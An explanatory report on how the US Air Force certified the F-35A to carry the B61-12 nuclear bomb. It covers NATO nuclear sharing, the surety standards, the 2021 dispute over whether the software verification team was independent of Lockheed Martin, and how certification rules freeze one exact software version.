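# Nuclear certification of the F-35A and frequent software updates

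## What is a dual-capable F-35A, and what does nuclear certification mean?

Nuclear certification is the process by which the US Air Force decides whether an aircraft, its software and the people who work on it may handle live nuclear weapons. The F-35A Lightning II completed that process in October 2023 and so became a dual-capable aircraft, one that can carry both conventional and nuclear weapons. Lockheed Martin builds the F-35, a stealth fighter, in three variants for the United States and its allies. The F-35A, which flies from ordinary runways, is the only variant with a nuclear role. The F-35B, which can land vertically, and the F-35C, which flies from aircraft carriers, are not certified.

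Breaking Defense's *F-35A officially certified to carry nuclear bomb* made the certification public. A spokesman for the F-35 Joint Program Office, the Pentagon office that manages the aircraft for all its users, told the publication that only US Air Force F-35As at designated units held the full certification. An Air Force spokesperson expected all of the service's F-35As to reach a nuclear-certified configuration eventually, but gave no date. The program office would not give any information about allied aircraft, citing US disclosure policy.

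### The bomb and the NATO arrangement

The B61-12 is a gravity bomb, meaning that an aircraft drops it and it falls to its target. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Nuclear Design Certification* (2024), the first B61 entered the US inventory in 1968 and work on this latest version began in 2012. It is about 12 feet long and weighs 825 pounds. Breaking Defense gives an estimated yield of up to 50 kilotons, equal to the explosive force of 50,000 tons of TNT. The bomb adds no new warheads to the stockpile, because its makers move warheads from older B61s into new housings.

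The U.S. Air Force authorizes specific pairings of aircraft type and B61 bomb model. Its *Safety Rules for U.S./NATO Dual Capable Aircraft* (2022) allow the F-15E, an older American fighter, and the European Tornado to carry the B61-3, the B61-4 or the B61-12. Of these bombs, the rules allow the F-35A to carry only the B61-12.

Under an arrangement that NATO calls nuclear sharing, the United States stores some of its B61 bombs at bases in allied European countries, and a number of allies supply aircraft and crews that could deliver them in a war. In peacetime the bombs stay under US control and custody, which NATO describes as absolute. A nuclear mission would need approval from NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every ally except France, and then, according to NATO in 2022, authorization from the US President and the British Prime Minister. Even then, American custodians keep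 each weapon until an authenticated execution message arrives, and they take it back if the allied crew does not use it.

NATO counted seven allies contributing dual-capable aircraft in February 2022 but did not name them. The Federation of American Scientists, cited by Breaking Defense, estimated that about 100 older B61s were in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey as of 2023. All of these countries except Turkey have chosen the F-35. Britain announced in June 2025 that it would also buy at least twelve F-35As for the NATO nuclear mission, which the Arms Control Association describes as the first time this millennium that Britain has expanded its nuclear role beyond submarines. A year later, *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says* (Höller, 2026) relayed a Financial Times account of talks on hosting American weapons in more countries, though the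 newspaper's source did not think an agreement was imminent.

Under nuclear sharing, allied aircraft that carry American bombs must meet American rules. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020) bars the service from letting a foreign force use US nuclear weapons until it has confirmation that the force's systems, equipment and procedures meet the criteria it applies to its own. The safety rules for dual-capable aircraft also forbid any unit, American or allied, to modify aircraft components that affect nuclear surety without US Air Force approval, and these components explicitly include software. The software that a Dutch or Italian F-35A with a nuclear role may fly therefore depends on decisions made in the United States.

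### What the flight software does

An operational flight program is the software that runs an aircraft's mission systems, and each release has a version number. On a modern fighter, most of the pilot's controls are inputs to a computer. When the pilot selects a weapon, software registers the choice, checks the condition of the weapon and its rack, calculates when to release the weapon, and sends the command. Engineers can change what the aircraft does by loading a new software version, without visibly changing the airframe. A software fault can also disable or alter a function even when every mechanical part works.

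The nuclear functions work in much the same way. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) cover any software that handles data used to target, arm, release or monitor a nuclear weapon, or to make it safe again. Commands for these functions often travel as data between pieces of software, or as messages over the digital wiring that links an aircraft's computers. As a physical safeguard, before anyone loads a bomb on an F-35A, the crew must set the nuclear consent switch to off, with its guard closed and sealed, and set the master arm switch to off. But a switch only registers a person's decision, and software may have to transmit that decision to the weapon. The sealed switch would be little help if the software issued a command nobody had given, or dropped a command to make the weapon safe.

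### The four surety standards

The measures that prevent accidental or unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon go under the name of nuclear surety, which takes in safety, security and control. Four standards sit at the top of the American system. In the current wording, from the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), they come to this:

1. A weapon that is in an accident, or that a crew jettisons, must not produce a nuclear explosion.
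2. Nobody may deliberately pre-arm, arm, launch or release a weapon except on emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority.
3. None of those steps may happen inadvertently, whether in normal conditions or in credible abnormal ones.
4. Nobody may gain unauthorized access to a weapon or interfere with it, physically or digitally, in a way that could lead to its loss or to any of those steps.

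Pre-arming means setting up the weapon so that arming or releasing it will start the sequence that leads to a detonation. For safety purposes, the Department of Defense counts any nuclear release of energy greater than the explosion of four pounds of TNT as a nuclear detonation, so the first standard covers all but the smallest partial detonations. The department defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event and adds that the word does not imply absolute assurance. Certifiers therefore judge whether the protective measures are good enough, without requiring proof that an accident is impossible.

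The official definition of surety also covers any degradation of the weapon's effectiveness, which the four standards leave out. On a plain reading, a software fault that stopped a bomb from working when its use had been properly ordered would also be a surety problem.

The digital part of the fourth standard dates from December 2024. Before then, the standard required only "adequate security" of nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* announced the change and attributed it to the growing use of digital technology in nuclear systems. It quoted the official Deborah Rosenblum as saying that the standards had not changed substantively since 1960. The new wording has no effect until the armed services revise their own rules. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) added the reissued instruction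 to the service's top-level policy in January 2026. The more detailed software manual, published in 2020 and amended in 2022, still has the old text. *DAFMAN 91-119 re-write* (Catanach, 2025) reports that Air Force Safety Center staff were working on a replacement in June 2025 and hoped to publish it later that year. The F-35A went through certification before these changes, under the older wording.

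### The two halves of certification

The Air Force turns the four standards into a yes or no for a particular aircraft in two stages.

Design certification is the finding that an aircraft, its software, its safety rules and its technical manuals meet the nuclear requirements. The program office starts with an impact statement, which describes the new system or modification and estimates what it could affect. Specialists at the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center and the Air Force Safety Center, together with the command that will fly the aircraft, then specify the evidence they want, and the program office writes a plan for producing it. Each plan is specific to its aircraft, so the number of tasks varies.

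The evidence falls under four headings. One is compatibility, which covers whether the aircraft and bomb work together mechanically, electrically, and in the conditions the bomb will meet in flight. This includes testing the aircraft's monitor and control system, which the aircraft uses to exchange signals with the bomb.

Under nuclear safety design, evaluators compare hardware and software with the Air Force's detailed safety criteria. Software normally also needs independent verification by an organization separate from the developer in management, funding and technical work. An aircraft can pass with shortcomings, but the program office must list each one, rate its risk and have a designated authority formally accept that risk.

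The weapon system safety rules govern what people may do with the finished combination. A group with members from the Air Force, the military commands, the Department of Energy and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency studies the system and drafts the rules. One rule requires at least two authorized people, each able to spot a wrong step by the other, to be present for almost any operation with a nuclear weapon. Others specify the F-35A switch settings described above. The rules still apply in wartime, but a commander may depart from most of them in an emergency.

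The technical manuals, which the Air Force calls technical orders, come last. They give step-by-step procedures for loading, maintaining and delivering the weapon. The responsible agency must approve them as complete, accurate and safe.

Operational certification is the finding that a unit's people, training and procedures are ready for the nuclear mission. The command that flies the aircraft qualifies its crews and technicians on their tasks, trains them in nuclear surety and enters them in a personnel reliability programme, which continuously reviews their trustworthiness. The unit must then earn a rating of "Ready" in an inspection. Operational certification cannot be completed before design certification. The Department of the Air Force defines nuclear certification as design certification plus the operational certification of a single unit. Each later unit must pass its own inspection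 before it counts as nuclear-capable, so the F-35A could hold a nuclear certification while most F-35A squadrons had no authority to handle nuclear bombs.

The signatures are spread over several organizations:

| What someone approves | Who signs or issues it | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center, Surety and Certification Division | Nuclear Compatibility Certification Statement |
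| Nuclear safety design | Air Force Safety Center, Weapons Safety Division | Nuclear Safety Design Certification letter |
| Weapon system safety rules | Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment approves; the Safety Center gives notice | Safety Rules Approval Letter |
| Technical manuals | The agency that manages the manuals | Technical Order Approval Notification Letter |
| The design half as a whole | Commander, Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center | Design Certification Summary |
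| The first unit's readiness | The command that flies the aircraft | Operational Certification Letter |
| The complete certification | Commander, Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center | Nuclear Certification Summary |

The program office approves the opening impact statement and supplies much of the evidence, but the Safety Center decides whether the design is safe. The Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which develops and produces US warheads, certifies the B61-12 bomb. The Department of Defense Inspector General cites a 2012 memorandum under which NNSA and the Nuclear Weapons Center share responsibility for compatibility between the aircraft and the bomb. Sandia, an NNSA laboratory, helps decide whether an aircraft needs monitor and control tests.

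The results go into a database, the Master Nuclear Certification List, which is the sole authority on what the Air Force has certified. Items marked "Nuclear" have passed both halves of certification. Those marked "Design" have passed only the first, and units may not use them in nuclear operations. The public cannot see the list, and the allies that host American bombs receive only a spreadsheet extract. Outsiders can read the certification rules in some detail, but they can learn the current status of a given aircraft or software version only from what officials choose to release.

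### Fixed versions and frequent releases

Commercial software companies routinely release new versions weekly or even daily. This practice, called continuous delivery, relies on mostly automated testing between development and use. The idea has spread to nuclear systems, and since 2022 the Department of the Air Force's software manual has included an attachment on the acceptable use of such methods.

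Machine learning brings another kind of change. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, rather than following rules written by engineers as a conventional program does. It stores what it has learned in its weights, often millions or billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. Retraining the model on new data changes those weights, so its behaviour can change even when the surrounding code stays the same.

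The Air Force certifies a specific version of an aircraft. For example, the Nuclear Weapons Center's April 2022 letter approving the design of the F-15E with the B61-12 names Operational Flight Program 8.0.1N in its title. Any later change that alters an item's certification status sends the item back to the first phase of the process. The F-35 programme, however, plans regular new releases, including those of Block 4, its current modernization effort.

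## How was the F-35A certified, and what was disputed?

Engineers checked one version of the F-35A's software, an operational flight program called Block 30P06.041-US, for the aircraft's nuclear role. The certification was completed almost 28 months after the final report on that check. For part of that time, the Air Force Safety Center and the F-35 Joint Program Office disagreed about whether the check had been independent. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Nuclear Design Certification of the F-15E, B-2* (2024) provides most of the public evidence on the dates and the disagreement, often in its footnotes.

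| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 March 2018 | Certification plan for the F-35A with the B61-12 |
| 21 June 2021 | Final report of the independent verification team on Block 30P06.041-US |
| 21 September 2021 | Last flight test, with two inert B61-12s |
| October 2021 | Safety Center objects that the software check was not independent |
| December 2021 | Program office records an agreed way forward |
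| 20 July 2022 | Safety Center issues the nuclear safety design letter |
| 29 September 2022 | Nuclear Weapons Center commander approves the design certification |
| 12 October 2023 | Operational certification, which completes the nuclear certification |
| March 2024 | Public disclosure |

### From the plan to the last flight test

The program office's certification plan for the F-35A dates from March 2018, but the work probably began much earlier. The plan's control number starts with NWC200708, while those of the F-15E and B-2 plans start with NWC201706 and NWC201508. If the digits give a year and month, the Nuclear Weapons Center opened its file on the F-35A in August 2007. This date is an inference, but it fits the program office's statement to Breaking Defense that certification took more than ten years. The office also said that 16 government and industry organizations were involved.

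Air Force rules required independent verification and validation of the software. A team analyses the requirements, design and code to catch errors before they spread to later stages of development (verification), and analyses and tests the finished program (validation). The F-35A team completed its final report in June 2021 and wrote that the aircraft's first nuclear capability would come with Block 30P06.041-US. The evaluators do not name the organization that supplied the team.

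The last flight test followed three months later, on 21 September, according to Hurtado's *The F-35A Passes Final Flight Test* (2021). The F-35 Joint Program Office's *F-35A Completes Key Milestone with release of B61-12 Joint Test Assemblies (JTAs)* (2021) reports that two F-35As flew from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada to Sandia's Tonopah Test Range, where their pilots dropped two non-nuclear copies of the bomb at different altitudes and speeds. These were the last of ten guided releases from the F-35A. Heflin's *F-35A reaches milestone test with refurbished nuclear gravity bombs* adds that this was the first time an F-35A close to operational standard had released the most realistic test version of the bomb.

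The flights ended testing on the aircraft, and specialists from the Departments of Defense and Energy could then start to analyse the data. Ten drops are useful evidence that the aircraft can release the bomb when the pilot orders it. They are much weaker evidence that the software would never issue a command nobody ordered, because such a fault might appear only in rare conditions that no test flight meets. The certifiers depended heavily on the software check to assess that risk, so it mattered who had carried it out and how freely they could work.

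### Approval and disclosure

The F-35A was the last of three aircraft to receive design certification with the B61-12 in 2022, after the F-15E in April and the B-2 in July. The titles of the F-15E and B-2 approval letters include a software version, but the F-35A letter's title refers only to the "F-35A/B61-12 Nuclear Weapon System". Outsiders therefore rely on the verification report for the version, and without the letter itself they cannot confirm that the final approval applied to the same release.

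Operational certification took 103 days from design approval for the F-15E and 378 days for the F-35A. The published documents contain no explanation for the difference, but F-15E units could already carry older B61 bombs and presumably had less to learn.

Even so, the F-35A was certified about three months before January 2024, the date the United States had promised its NATO allies. The War Zone found it unclear whether officials had deliberately brought the date forward. US military officials did not publicly confirm the certification until five months later, when Breaking Defense asked about it. The Inspector General's report of May 2024 still describes the F-15E as the only fully certified aircraft of the three, because it reflects the situation in October 2023, when work on the report finished.

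### What the certificate covers

The certification applies to the F-35A with the B61-12, and only at US units that the Air Force has designated for the nuclear role. Hurtado reports that an Air Combat Command officer said in October 2021 that not every F-35 would become nuclear capable. But in 2024 the same command expected all Air Force F-35As to reach a nuclear-certified configuration. These statements can both be true if "configuration" refers to the aircraft and "capable" also covers the unit that flies it. Heflin explains that only units with a nuclear mission will get the equipment and staff needed to configure and maintain nuclear-capable F-35s. Other squadrons would also lack the necessary qualifications, infrastructure and access to the bombs.

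The date of 12 October 2023 likewise marks only when the first unit passed, and the public statements do not identify that unit. This may explain why Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted by The War Zone in March 2024, wrote that nuclear units in Europe would now begin their operational certification, although the program office had just described that stage as complete. The two statements are consistent if one unit had passed and the European units had not.

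The F-35A does not need the Block 4 upgrade to use the B61-12 bomb, according to an Air Force spokesperson, who told Breaking Defense that the bomb was compatible with any F-35 certified as dual-capable. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 24 No. 20* had earlier described nuclear carriage as something Block 4 would eventually allow. The confusion may come from how the programme organized its work. In 2021 the F-35 Joint Program Office called the B61-12 the first weapon to complete integration during the F-35's modernization phase, so the bomb could have been part of that effort without depending on the full upgrade. The certifiers also did not have to wait for Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), the newer computer hardware and base software on which much of Block 4 depends, and which was running late.

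### The objection of October 2021

Less than a month after the last flight test, the chief of the Safety Center's Weapons Safety Division objected to the software check. The chief sent a memorandum dated 15 October to the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment, with a title that began "Violation of Independence". A later Safety Center document cites another memorandum, dated 13 October, to the program office. Unless one of these references is a mistake, the division complained first to the program office and two days later to the Under Secretary's office.

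The instruction the chief cited required a verification organization to be independent of the prime contractor, here Lockheed Martin. The U.S. Air Force had already replaced that instruction in March 2020 and moved parts of it into other documents. This probably made little difference to the argument, because the software manual from the same month contained the same requirement, and the Inspector General's evaluators applied both documents to the F-35A.

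The complaints in the public version of the evaluation concern how the program office formed the verification team and how far Lockheed Martin was involved in the team's work. The Pentagon withheld nearly all of the detail. One entry begins "The prime contractor changed the F-35A" and then breaks off. A footnote to the missing text defines a "finding" as any potential failure, discrepancy or shortfall that the team identified. The complaint may therefore have been that Lockheed Martin changed the software in response to the team's findings while verification was still under way, in which case some of the team's earlier results might no longer have applied to the final software. This is a reconstruction from fragments, but it would also explain why the evaluators later asked for rules on software changes during verification.

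### What the team wrote about Lockheed Martin

The best public evidence on the contractor's role is the team's final report. Colonel Andrew Lazar, who headed the Weapons Safety Division by 2024, quoted from it in a memorandum to the Inspector General. The team wrote that Lockheed Martin "was reluctant to provide full access to the source code and laboratories". Source code is a program as engineers write it, before other software translates it into computer instructions.

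The team received the code for the dual-capable functions rather than full access. Lockheed Martin made representatives from each area of the software available and advised the team on where to find the relevant parts. For testing, the team used a Lockheed Martin laboratory, which the company's engineers configured and ran. The team wrote that it had strived for independence throughout but had to rely on Lockheed Martin at times.

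Program office officials explained to the evaluators that the Air Force has no F-35 test laboratory, equipment or software of its own for this kind of check, because these are proprietary to Lockheed Martin.

The choice of code matters because a team that sees only part of the aircraft's software can establish that this part obeys the safety rules, but will find it harder to establish that nothing elsewhere can interfere with it. To address this risk, the 2022 version of the Department of the Air Force manual calls for the strictest check of any component that shares unprotected memory with nuclear-critical software, even if the component has no nuclear function itself. A team that relies on the developer to identify the relevant code may never learn that such a component exists.

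The developer's help in the laboratory creates a subtler problem, because whoever configures a test decides which conditions it reproduces. If the developer's engineers have misunderstood how the bomb or the aircraft behaves, they may, even in good faith, build the same misunderstanding into both the software and the test, and the software will pass.

The evaluators use only the general term "independent verification and validation" for the F-35A check. They do not say whether it included a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, the strictest check in the manual, which also looks for unintended functions and sabotage. If it did, dependence on the developer would be a more serious weakness, because a search for sabotage must consider that someone at the developer may have planted a fault.

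### The December settlement

In December 2021 the program office's manager for mission systems issued a memorandum recording the two sides' agreement. The evaluators date it 6 December in one footnote and 9 December in another. By their account, the agreement was meant to ensure that the verification and its documentation were correct and complete before the Safety Center gave its approval.

The public version omits the terms. The team may have received more code or repeated some of its tests, or it may only have documented its existing work more fully. The Safety Center issued its letter seven months later, which left time for substantial further work, but other parts of the safety review could also explain the gap.

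On 9 August 2022, twenty days after the letter, the Department of the Air Force amended the software manual and listed clearer rules on independence among the changes. The amended manual bars the developer and the verification team from belonging to the same company. They may use the same laboratory, but not at the same time, and the team must explain what it did to stay independent. No public document connects the amendment to the F-35A. The new wording also does not clearly settle a case like the F-35A's, in which the developer's engineers operated the laboratory during the verification team's tests.

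### The Inspector General's evaluation

The DoD Office of Inspector General originally planned to evaluate the entire nuclear certification of all three aircraft, including compliance with Department of Energy requirements, though its announcement warned that the objective might change. The final evaluation covers only design certification, and only Department of Defense and Air Force requirements.

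The evaluators worked from July 2022 to October 2023. For each task in each aircraft's certification plan, they asked for a document showing that it was complete and checked the document for the proper signatures and dates. They also interviewed officials at the Safety Center, the Nuclear Weapons Center, the program offices and several other organizations. Because of the October 2021 objection, they also compared the team's findings on the F-35A with other safety analyses, met the team and reviewed emails. They did not assess whether the certification was technically accurate, and they used no outside technical experts.

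They concluded that the Air Force had met all the design certification requirements for the three aircraft. They also found that the F-35A verification team had stayed independent of both the program office and Lockheed Martin, citing the interviews, the team's signed statement of independence, and the Safety Center's acceptance of the check in July 2022.

The evaluators blamed the dispute on unclear rules. They reviewed the March 2020 version of the software manual, which was the one in force during the F-35A check. It required three kinds of independence without defining any of them, and it did not address use of a contractor's laboratory. Inspector General Robert Storch warned, in a DoD Office of Inspector General press release, that without clear guidance the Air Force risked incorrectly certifying current or future aircraft. The evaluators made four recommendations for the manual, asking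 for procedures to:

1. select a verification team;
2. define technical, managerial and financial independence, comply with each, and document the team's independence with the Safety Center;
3. govern the use of a contractor's laboratory, equipment and software when the team has no access to government ones;
4. set out who is responsible for documenting software changes during verification and coordinating them with the contractor.

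The Air Force's Chief of Safety and the commander of the Nuclear Weapons Center accepted all four. The Chief of Safety pointed out that the 2022 amendment and a June 2023 memorandum had already clarified some of the rules, and said a full rewrite was planned to be finished in April 2025.

The Pentagon redacted parts of the published evaluation as controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but may be withheld by the government. The redactions include the number of certification tasks for each aircraft, the lists of those tasks, most of the October 2021 complaints, and the conclusion that the Safety Center's division chief drew from those complaints. They also include a summary of an earlier Inspector General report on the certification of aircraft monitor and control systems.

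### The Safety Center's reply

The Chief of Safety accepted the recommendations but attached Lazar's memorandum of 14 March 2024, which disputed the finding on independence. Lazar agreed that the F-35A had eventually gained certification in line with all the appropriate Air Force rules. But he wrote that the verification team had not maintained its independence throughout, citing the team's own report and the October 2021 memorandum as proof, and that the verification had not followed the certification plan. He proposed saying instead that the verification had initially failed to comply and that the Safety Center had to intervene to correct it.

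In the draft that Lazar quoted, the evaluators listed the F-35A certification plan among the documents behind their finding on independence. They made one relevant change in the final version, removing the plan from that list, but kept the finding the same.

In their published response, the evaluators wrote that the Safety Center had not provided documents showing a violation of the three Air Force publications used as criteria in the evaluation. They argued that the certification plan was not a regulation and said they had no evidence that the check had departed from it. They also noted that the details of the check were outside the scope of their evaluation.

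### Weighing the two accounts

The evaluators had fairly strong evidence that the required documents existed, that the right officials had signed them, and that the Safety Center had accepted the software check before design certification. Their method was suited to checking these points, and Lazar did not dispute them.

The evaluators' finding that the team stayed independent is much less well supported. It relies partly on statements from the team and the program office, whose conduct was the subject of the complaint. The Safety Center's acceptance letter is better evidence, but it came after the settlement, from the same division that later denied that the team had been independent throughout. The letter is therefore compatible with Lazar's version of events. The evaluators also treated the details of the check as outside their scope, so it is hard to see how they could reach a firm conclusion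 about how the team had conducted it.

Their argument about the plan is also weak. They had tested each aircraft's compliance against the tasks in its plan, so a departure from the plan would seem relevant even if the plan is not a regulation. Department of the Air Force rules also direct readers to the plan for an aircraft's specific certification requirements.

The Safety Center's evidence is also limited. The team's report shows that the team depended on Lockheed Martin for access, guidance and laboratory staff, but not that Lockheed Martin influenced the results or that the team missed a fault. Because the rules did not define technical independence, nobody could have measured exactly how far the team fell short of it. The Safety Center may also be partly responsible for the late objection. The 2020 manual required the program office to get the Center's agreement that a team was independent,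 but the complaint about how this team was formed came almost four months after the team's final report. The published documents do not show whether the program office ever asked for that agreement.

Lazar's proposed wording fits the public evidence better than the evaluators' finding does. The team had at best incomplete technical independence when it reported in June 2021, and the Safety Center later judged that the problems had been fixed. Outsiders cannot check that judgement while the December terms remain unpublished. Nothing in the public documents indicates that the certified software is unsafe.

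### Why access to code matters again at every recertification

The same difficulty is likely to return whenever a new software version needs a full independent check. Under the amended Department of the Air Force manual, the verification team should examine the source code and may not rely on documentation alone. It should then rebuild the program from that code and compare the result, bit for bit, with the program the developer delivered. A match shows that the software going into the aircraft is the software the team examined. A team with only extracts of the code could make these checks for parts of the program at most.

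Even a modest change to certified software can require wide access. If the new version needs a cross-check analysis, the team must analyse every component that interfaces with the changed software, as well as the changes themselves. Knowledge from the earlier check is of limited help. Even if Lockheed Martin correctly identified all the relevant code in Block 30P06.041-US, developers may have moved functions or added connections between components by the next version. A team would need enough access to check for such changes itself.

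As long as Lockheed Martin controls the code and the only suitable laboratory, the program office has to get access for each new check, possibly close to a fielding date. More frequent releases would add to this burden. The Inspector General's third recommendation would set rules for using the company's laboratory, but none of the four recommendations would give the government its own laboratory or a right to the full source code.

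## What exactly is frozen when the software is certified?

When the Air Force certifies an aircraft's software for the nuclear mission, it approves one exact version, including the data files that affect how the software behaves. Units may use only this version, called the certified configuration, in nuclear operations. If even a single bit changes, the software no longer matches the approved version.

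The rules come from DAFMAN 91-119, the Department of the Air Force's manual on nuclear weapon software, and apply to all of the service's nuclear weapon systems. A program office that cannot comply with a rule may ask for a deviation. The public cannot see how the F-35A's software meets each rule, or whether it has any deviations.

### Critical Signals

A critical function is one that readies a nuclear weapon for use. A Critical Signal is an action or message that deliberately helps to activate a critical function, or to disable one and so make the weapon safe. The manual lists seven types. One of them, launch, starts the motors of a ground-launched missile. The other six can apply to an aircraft with a bomb:

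| Critical Signal | What it does |
|---|---|
| Authorize | Unlocks the weapon for use, for example through a coded lock called a Permissive Action Link |
| Prearm, and consent to prearm | Takes the first, reversible step at the start of a nuclear mission |
| Arm | Readies the weapon so that a signal from its fuze will operate the firing system |
| Navigation validation | Confirms the target's location before the fuze can work |
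| Release | Separates the weapon from the aircraft |
| Safing Command | Makes the weapon safe, by preventing its release or disabling its ability to detonate |

Every Critical Signal must start with an authorized person's action, which the manual calls human intent. The Safing Command is a partial exception. The manual treats the intent behind it as implicit, so the aircraft should also send it automatically after a failure that could affect other Critical Signals.

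### From the cockpit to the bomb

A pilot's consent to prearm shows how a Critical Signal travels. On the F-35A, the pilot presumably gives it with the guarded nuclear consent switch. The Department of the Air Force rules imply roughly this sequence, though the F-35A's own design may differ in detail:

1. The pilot operates a control. Each nuclear command needs its own control, a toggle switch or a distinctive series of button presses, so that a second press of the same button cannot turn "lock" into "unlock".
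2. The software checks that all the conditions for the command hold. If they do not, it sends nothing and alerts the pilot.
3. The software represents the command as a complex pattern of ones and zeros, as different as possible from every other valid command. Even if two bits flip by accident, the result must not be another valid command.
4. The command travels towards the weapon in a form that resists corruption and forgery. The receiving software checks it down to the bit, and the sending software erases its own copy.
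5. Before release, the software confirms that the Critical Signals have gone through. It also needs two separate human actions, neither of which a person could perform by accident. Prearming and release together meet this requirement.

Prearming also involves a pattern of bits called the unique signal. The software must not store this pattern in a directly usable form, and may assemble it only after the operator acts. So a fault that sends the wrong piece of memory to the weapon should not be able to prearm it.

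The pilot must be able to reverse the process with a single action at any time before release. The software must then cancel its earlier signals and try to send the Safing Command, which takes priority over every other type of message.

If the software loses a command to prearm, the manual normally treats this as a reliability problem, because the mission may fail but the weapon stays safe. If the software loses the pilot's withdrawal of consent, the manual treats this as a safety problem, because the weapon may stay prearmed. One suggested remedy is a small separate device that monitors a regular "keep alive" message from the main processor. If the messages stop for long enough, the device deactivates all critical functions.

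### Which software is nuclear-critical

Software is nuclear-critical if it can affect a Critical Signal or block a Safing Command. According to the Department of the Air Force, a component qualifies if it is designed to interpret the signal. It also qualifies if it could alter the signal in a way that wrongly activates a critical function or stops the system from returning to a safe state, unless the receiver can verify the signal's source and contents. A component does not qualify just because a signal passes through it.

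The manual gives the example of a component that converts a prearm command from one digital form to another. If the command is encrypted, the component can neither read it nor change it in any meaningful way, so the component is not nuclear-critical.

Software that combines readings from several navigation sources would probably fall inside the certification boundary because it affects navigation validation, even though it has nothing to do with the pilot's weapon controls. Mission-planning software is outside the boundary and needs no nuclear safety certification. According to the manual, this is because the operator establishes human intent later, by entering the target data into the weapon system. The nuclear safety check would therefore not cover an error in the planning software itself.

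To find the boundary on a particular aircraft, the program office must trace each Critical Signal from the person's action to the weapon. It must list every component on the way, what it could do to the signal, and how the design protects the signal. The office is also responsible for making sure that the components that affect Critical Signals are designed to need as few updates as possible.

Keeping those components in separate memory helps, but putting them on a different core of the same processor is usually not enough, because the cores generally share memory. The F-35A's analysis is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its operational flight program is nuclear-critical.

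The Safety Center certifies a software release as a whole, not just its nuclear-critical components, because components that are safe separately may interact dangerously when they share a processor or exchange data. The Master Nuclear Certification List can still show components as separate entries. After certification, the manual allows frequent updates to the other components under strict conditions of separation.

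### How the rules fix a version

A program office may put only certified configurations into operational use. Verification should show that the version it proposes to field is identical to the certified one, because a safety check provides evidence about the software the team examined, and any other version might behave differently.

The program office may submit a version only if it meets every nuclear surety requirement, except those with an approved deviation. It should not submit a version with a known safety defect and promise to fix it later. The Department of the Air Force wording is slightly inconsistent, because the main text merely allows the Safety Center to reject these partial releases, while a 2022 attachment prohibits them. A partial release would save no time, because the later fix would change the software and the Safety Center would still have to certify the whole release.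 Developers may still deliver unfinished versions to the program office during development.

#### Rebuilding the program

Reviewing the source code alone would not reveal that the delivered program came from a different copy, or that someone had tampered with the compiler, the software that turns source code into machine code. The manual therefore says the verification team should also rebuild the program and compare it, bit for bit, with the developer's. Binding requirements in the manual use "shall" instead of "should", so a team could probably justify another method.

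The comparison works only if the same source code always produces the same program, so the manual calls for reproducible compilation. It also forbids just-in-time compilation, in which the computer generates machine code while the program runs.

The verification team needs the same tools as the developer but should get most of them from the original suppliers. If the developer's copy of the compiler had been altered, the program the team built would probably differ from the developer's. Separate copies would not help if the supplier had planted the fault. To reduce that risk, developers must buy their tools without revealing that the tools are for a nuclear weapon system.

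#### One changed byte

Suppose, as an invented example, that a data file tells the keep-alive device how many seconds to wait before it deactivates the critical functions. The certified value is five. A computer can store this number in one byte, which is eight bits. If someone changes the five to a seven, a single bit changes:

| | Previous byte | Waiting time | Next byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified file | 01001011 | 00000101 | 11100010 |
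| File proposed for fielding | 01001011 | 00000111 | 11100010 |
| Match? | Yes | No | Yes |

A bit-for-bit comparison of two files fails if a single byte differs, even if the other hundred million are identical and the change only corrects the spelling of a menu item. The comparison shows that the files differ, and engineers then have to work out whether the difference matters. The advantage of such a strict test is that nobody can leave out a change because it looked too small to mention.

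The change in this example counts as a software change even though nobody touched the program's instructions. The Department of the Air Force defines software to include scripts, external parameters, configuration files and data files that affect what the weapon system does. On a plain reading, the definition is broad enough to include the weights of a machine-learning model. It also covers programmable chips, whose logic engineers can rewrite.

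Target coordinates change from mission to mission, so nobody could freeze them in advance. The manual instead protects them as a Critical Signal.

#### Keeping the version fixed in the aircraft

Software must not be able to modify its own instructions or those of another application. Otherwise certified software could change during a flight, and a comparison made before takeoff would not detect the change.

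Developers can meet part of this rule through memory protection. The processor treats the program's instructions as read-only and does not execute anything in the areas that store values that change as the program runs, such as the aircraft's current position.

Other rules limit changes in how the program uses memory. The software must use the same memory layout every time it runs. The manual also restricts wear-levelling, which moves data around a flash memory chip so that no part wears out early, because moving the data reduces confidence in earlier tests.

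The approved program still has to reach the aircraft intact. Encryption, digital signatures or similar methods normally protect it during transfer. When the aircraft's computers start, they must check that the software is genuine before running it, using a method such as cryptographic secure boot. They must also treat loading as failed until they receive confirmation that it succeeded. If the software later detects an unauthorized change to its code, it must stop all Critical Signals and return to a safe state.

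These measures also preserve any faults that the original checks missed. Correcting one would change the certified software, so the program office could not simply install the fix.

### What can still change on the aircraft

Certification fixes some of the aircraft's hardware as well as its software. Under the Department of the Air Force's certification instruction, the Nuclear Weapons Center issues a statement defining the aircraft's certified configuration. The U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF)*, an older edition of the military standard on nuclear compatibility, defined an aircraft's nuclear configuration by the hardware and software of its avionics (electronic systems) and its weapon delivery system. By that definition, a new mission computer or bomb rack would change the configuration, but a new tyre would not. A newer edition, issued in 2017, may define it differently.

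The rules are looser for ordinary equipment used with nuclear weapons. The Department of the Air Force's companion manual on weapon system design requires approval for modifications that could affect features such as load-bearing structure, brakes or software, or that would break its design rules. Someone has to judge the likely effect of each modification, whereas a bit-for-bit comparison of software requires no such judgement, at least until a difference turns up.

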